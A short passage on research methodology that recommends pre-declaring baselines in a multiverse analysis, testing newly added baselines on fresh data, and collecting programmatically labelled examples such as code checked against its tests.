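A multiverse analysis also needs a declaration, because someone still has to decide which baselines are reasonable. The researcher can list the full set in advance, name the comparison that will decide the claim, and report the rest as context. If a new baseline turns out to matter, the researcher can add it to the table with a label and test it on fresh data. Holding back half of the existing data for that test would make each margin about 1.4 times as noisy. Collecting new examples is usually better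 when a program can label them, for example by checking whether code passes its tests.
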